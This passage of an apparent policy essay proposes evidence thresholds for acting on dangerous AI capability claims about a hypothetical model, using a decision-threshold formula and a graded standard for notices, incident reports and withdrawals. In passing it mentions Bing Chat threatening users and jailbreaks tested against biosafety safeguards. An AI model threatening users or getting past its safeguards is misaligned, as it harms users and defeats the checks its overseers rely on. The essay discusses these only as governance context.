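A single success may come from a leaked answer, a faulty grader or a human hint, and a second tester has a good chance of noticing. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in AI safety. In most of machine learning, researchers must share more evidence for more important claims, but the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. The argument applies to warnings as well as to claims that a model is safe, because a warning can make a company lose its product and defenders lose a tool.

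OpenAI's bounty program applies a strict version of this standard by requiring attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least half the time. The rule keeps staff from spending time on flukes.

The standard works badly if the developer itself has to repeat the result. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of developers getting much less out of their models than others did. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. These developers had no outside claim to refute. A developer that hopes a claim is false has even less reason to try hard, so its failure to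 repeat the result is weak evidence.

### Require evidence that the model adds to the danger

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would change the rules for AI only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as one of many people calling for more evidence. The best argument for this standard, which Anthropic made over Fable 5, is that even a true claim may not be a reason to act if attackers can already do the same thing with other tools.

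A stricter version would require evidence that the model helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this by *U*, the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not help. If people can't do the task at all without the model but can with it, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would apply the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, this could be a false alarm. If the groups with and without the model are the same size and only one participant succeeds, there is a 50% chance that this person was in the group with the model even if the model is useless, and *U* would then be infinite.

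Human studies are too slow for a first report. Casado was writing about new regulation, not private notices about a single model. But a law that required evidence of human uplift before any report would, in practice, delay reports by months.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The argument about evidence became prominent in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

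Casper and colleagues replied that demands for proof have a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They add that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

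The tobacco comparison shows that people can use a call for evidence to stall, but not that Bommasani and colleagues were stalling. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't refute its argument.

In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, for example by making them keep records or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

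The two sides agree more about reporting than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want early warnings, reports of harm after release and a protocol for deciding whom to warn. They propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability, to candidate responses, so that people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appeared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani helped write, counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. By that standard, Q's exploit is evidence even if nobody has used it.

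People may still disagree about the downside of a reporting duty. Casper and colleagues call the downside of one process rule, the registration of large models, "practically negligible" because it amounts to some extra paperwork. They answer the objection that process rules lead to restrictions by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. The Fable 5 order weakens that reply, because officials restricted two models after a report that nobody had fully tested. A reporting duty has little downside only if the people who receive the reports don't treat them as proof.

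This is the main reason to match the evidence to the consequence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach to sorting reports, based on a system CISA uses for software flaws. Its levels, which include "Track", "Attend" and "Act", indicate what the recipient should do, not only how bad the flaw is.

### A rule for deciding when to act

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

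The same reasoning works for capability claims. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the cost of acting on a false claim and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting costs *F*(1 − *p*) on average, because the action is a mistake only if the claim is false. Ignoring the claim costs *Mp* on average. Acting is therefore better when *Mp* > *F*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

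Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write the medical threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treatment and *H* the harm. This is the same formula, with *B* in place of *M* and *H* in place of *F*. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

*M* includes only the harm that the action would prevent, minus the action's downsides when the claim is true. If rival models can do everything Q can, withdrawing Q prevents almost nothing, so *M* is small even if the exploit looks alarming. Comparing Q with other tools to see how much danger it adds therefore mainly changes the estimate of *M*, while repeating the test or searching for leaked answers changes the estimate of *p*.

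Suppose a confidential notice about Q has *F* = 1 and *M* = 20. The notice makes sense if the claim has more than a 1/21 (about 5%) chance of being true. If a withdrawal has *F* = 30 and *M* = 20, the threshold is 30/50, or 60%. These values of *F* and *M* are assumptions in arbitrary units.

Suppose the first evidence gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. The developer should send the notice but not withdraw the model. A second team then repeats the result in a test that a true claim would pass 90% of the time and a false one 10%. This result is nine times more likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 (0.25) to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The probability is now 2.25/3.25, or about 69%, which is just enough to justify withdrawal.

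The factor of nine applies only if the repeat could have exposed an error. If the second team used the same faulty grader, the probability would stay at 20%.

If the repeat had failed, the probability would have fallen to about 3%, too low even for a notice. But few failed repeats lower the probability that much. If the claim is that Q succeeds in 5% of attempts, ten failures in a row lower the probability only from 20% to 13%, so the developer should still send the notice.

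### When the assumed costs change

Only the ratio of *M* to *F* matters, and different assumptions can reverse the decision.

| Action and assumption | *F* | *M* | Threshold | Act at 20%? | Act at 69%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | 1 | 20 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that may leak and set off a hasty restriction | 6 | 20 | 23% | No | Yes |
| Filter that blocks one class of requests | 4 | 20 | 17% | Yes | Yes |
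| Withdrawal | 30 | 20 | 60% | No | Yes |
| Withdrawal when rivals can do nearly the same | 30 | 2 | 94% | No | No |
| Withdrawal when many people could die | 30 | 200 | 13% | Yes | Yes |

For a claim with a 20% chance of being true, the notice remains the right choice as long as *M* is more than four times *F*. The case for withdrawal depends much more on the exact estimates. If the claim had started at 10% instead of 20%, the same successful repeat would have raised it only to 50%, below the 60% needed for withdrawal. If a successful repeat had been five times as likely under a true claim as under a false one, instead of nine times, the result would have been 56%, which is also too low.

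The calculation so far treats the probability and the losses as independent. *The threshold model revisited* also considers cases where they are dependent, which may include capability claims. If a second team repeats Q's exploit easily, attackers probably can too, so the repeat raises *M* as well as *p*. Raising *M* from 20 to 30 would lower the threshold for withdrawal from 60% to 50%.

An official can also wait for a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds that doctors use for the probability of disease. They neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Suppose testing Q takes a few days, during which Q does 2 units of harm if the claim is true. With the figures above, the official should test first if the probability is between about 16% and 88%.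 The official should therefore not withdraw Q at 69% if a second informative test is available within days. If Q would do 10 units of harm during the wait, the upper threshold would fall to about 71%.

People don't follow such rules exactly. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, invented cases of suspected blood clots in the lung and of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit of treatment shrank relative to the harm, which the formula predicts. But a model that also included regret and intuition fitted their choices better than the formula alone. Officials who fear blame for an attack may likewise act too early, and developers who fear losing sales may act too late. They would do better to agree on rough values of *F* and *M* before anyone makes a claim.

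### A graded standard for four duties

The standard in the table below is this reference's synthesis, not an existing rule. It uses *M* = 20 throughout, and each duty also requires the checks in the rows above it.

| Duty | *F* and threshold | Checks to complete first | Checks that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer triage | 0.1; 0.5% | The report names a model, a task and an output | All others |
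| Confidential notice | 1; 5% | A record of the run with the exact version and settings; an expert finds the output plausible; a quick search shows that it is not trivial or already on record | Repeat, search for leaked answers, full comparison with other tools |
| Formal incident report | 8; 29% | The output works on a clean system or a safe substitute; someone else has repeated the result, unless harm has already occurred | Success rate, root cause, full comparison with other tools |
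| Restriction or withdrawal | 30; 60% | An independent repeat with a separate way of checking success; a search for leaked answers; a comparison with tools that would remain available; a review of narrower measures | Precise success rate, new human uplift study |

In triage, the developer dates the report, saves the model version and any logs, and starts trying to repeat the result. This takes so little work that almost any specific report justifies it.

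A confidential notice goes only to people who can test the claim or defend against the capability, such as a government testing body or the maintainers of the affected software. It should list the checks that nobody has done yet, so that recipients don't mistake the notice for a finding.

A formal incident report creates an official record and may lead to an investigation, so a false one does more damage. But if someone has already used the capability to do harm, the report could help stop the attacker. Raising *M* to 80 to reflect this lowers the threshold from 29% to 9%, so a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. Developers would still have to meet any earlier legal deadline.

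The 60% threshold applies to a full withdrawal. A filter that blocks one class of requests needs much less evidence, since it doesn't affect most users and the developer can easily remove it. The comparison with other tools should be complete before any broader restriction. For software, this usually takes only hours, as it did in the Fable 5 case. For a claim about biology, the comparison has to rely on the most recent human trial instead of a new one.

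An authority may have to restrict a model before these checks are complete because the harm would be irreversible. The restriction should be as narrow as possible and lapse after a few days unless the authority has completed the repeat and the comparison. Without an expiry date, an emergency measure could easily become a withdrawal based on 20% evidence.

### How the standard could fail

Weak reports could overwhelm the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues guess that it would receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, and would give it 15 staff and about $8 million, or between $8,000 and $80,000 per report. If 1,000 reports only just passed the 5% threshold, about 950 of them would be false. O'Brien and colleagues note that CyberTipline, a US hotline for child sexual abuse material, has had trouble managing its reports.

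Staff who spend a day on a false report may leave a true one waiting, so *F* rises with the number of reports. If *F* rose from 1 to 3, the threshold for a notice would rise from 5% to 13%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving priority to known evaluators, who could sign their reports electronically. That would save time, but newcomers would wait longer, and after a release anyone may discover a dangerous capability. Sorting reports by the quality of their evidence would be fairer, since a newcomer can supply a complete record of a run as well as a famous laboratory can.

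Developers could also delay on purpose. The deadline for a notice should therefore be counted from when the developer receives a report with the required evidence, not from when it confirms the claim. If the developer has no result by the deadline, it should send the notice anyway and mark the claim as untested. A failed attempt to reproduce the capability should count against the claim only if the developer states how many attempts it made, what scaffold and budget it used, and whether safeguards were on.

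A developer that fears lawsuits may also prefer not to write anything down. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case in which a company's internal messages about a risk counted against it. Requiring developers to keep a dated record of every report would remove that option.

Trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold a notice, because a recipient can test what Q does without knowing how the developer built it. O'Brien and colleagues would leave the model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports. Secret government evidence is harder to deal with, because an official may have a good reason to restrict a model but be unable to publish that reason.

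Under the graded standard, secret evidence can support a notice. For a restriction, someone independent of the deciding office should see the evidence and say publicly which checks are complete. An official who can't show the evidence to any independent reviewer should be able to impose only a short, narrow restriction, much as Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit what a paper may conclude from restricted evidence. This rule could occasionally delay a justified withdrawal, but without it any office could withdraw a model by calling its reasons secret.

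The hardest case is a severe claim that nobody can safely reproduce, for example that Q can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A specialist can read the output in private, and a laboratory can test a harmless substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a substitute that explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, so even an accepted substitute could predict performance only roughly. OpenAI's private bounty programme uses a predefined biosafety challenge to test whether a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, without anyone having to make a pathogen. A successful jailbreak doesn't show that the model's answers would work in a laboratory.

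These checks are weaker than a full repeat. If a specialist is three times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one, approval raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to 43%. A successful substitute test of the same strength would then raise it to 69%, assuming the same mistake could not affect both checks. It could easily affect both if the specialist also designed the substitute test.

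With so much at stake, the formula may not require even this. If *M* is 200, the threshold for withdrawal is 13%, and the claim's probability was already 20% before anyone checked it. The formula is easy to abuse, because a claimant who says that *M* is 3,000 can demand a withdrawal on a 1% chance. An assessor should count only the harm that withdrawing this model would prevent, and should lower *p* for every doubtful step between the model's answer and the disaster.

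The developer usually has options between withdrawing Q and ignoring the claim. With *F* = 4 and *M* = 200, blocking the relevant biology requests makes sense even if the claim has only a 2% probability of being true, and Q stays available for other work while specialists examine the claim. If Q's weights are already public, however, a filter on the developer's service can't stop people who run their own copies, and withdrawal would do little better. The notice should therefore go at once to people who can strengthen other defences, such as the companies that screen orders for DNA.
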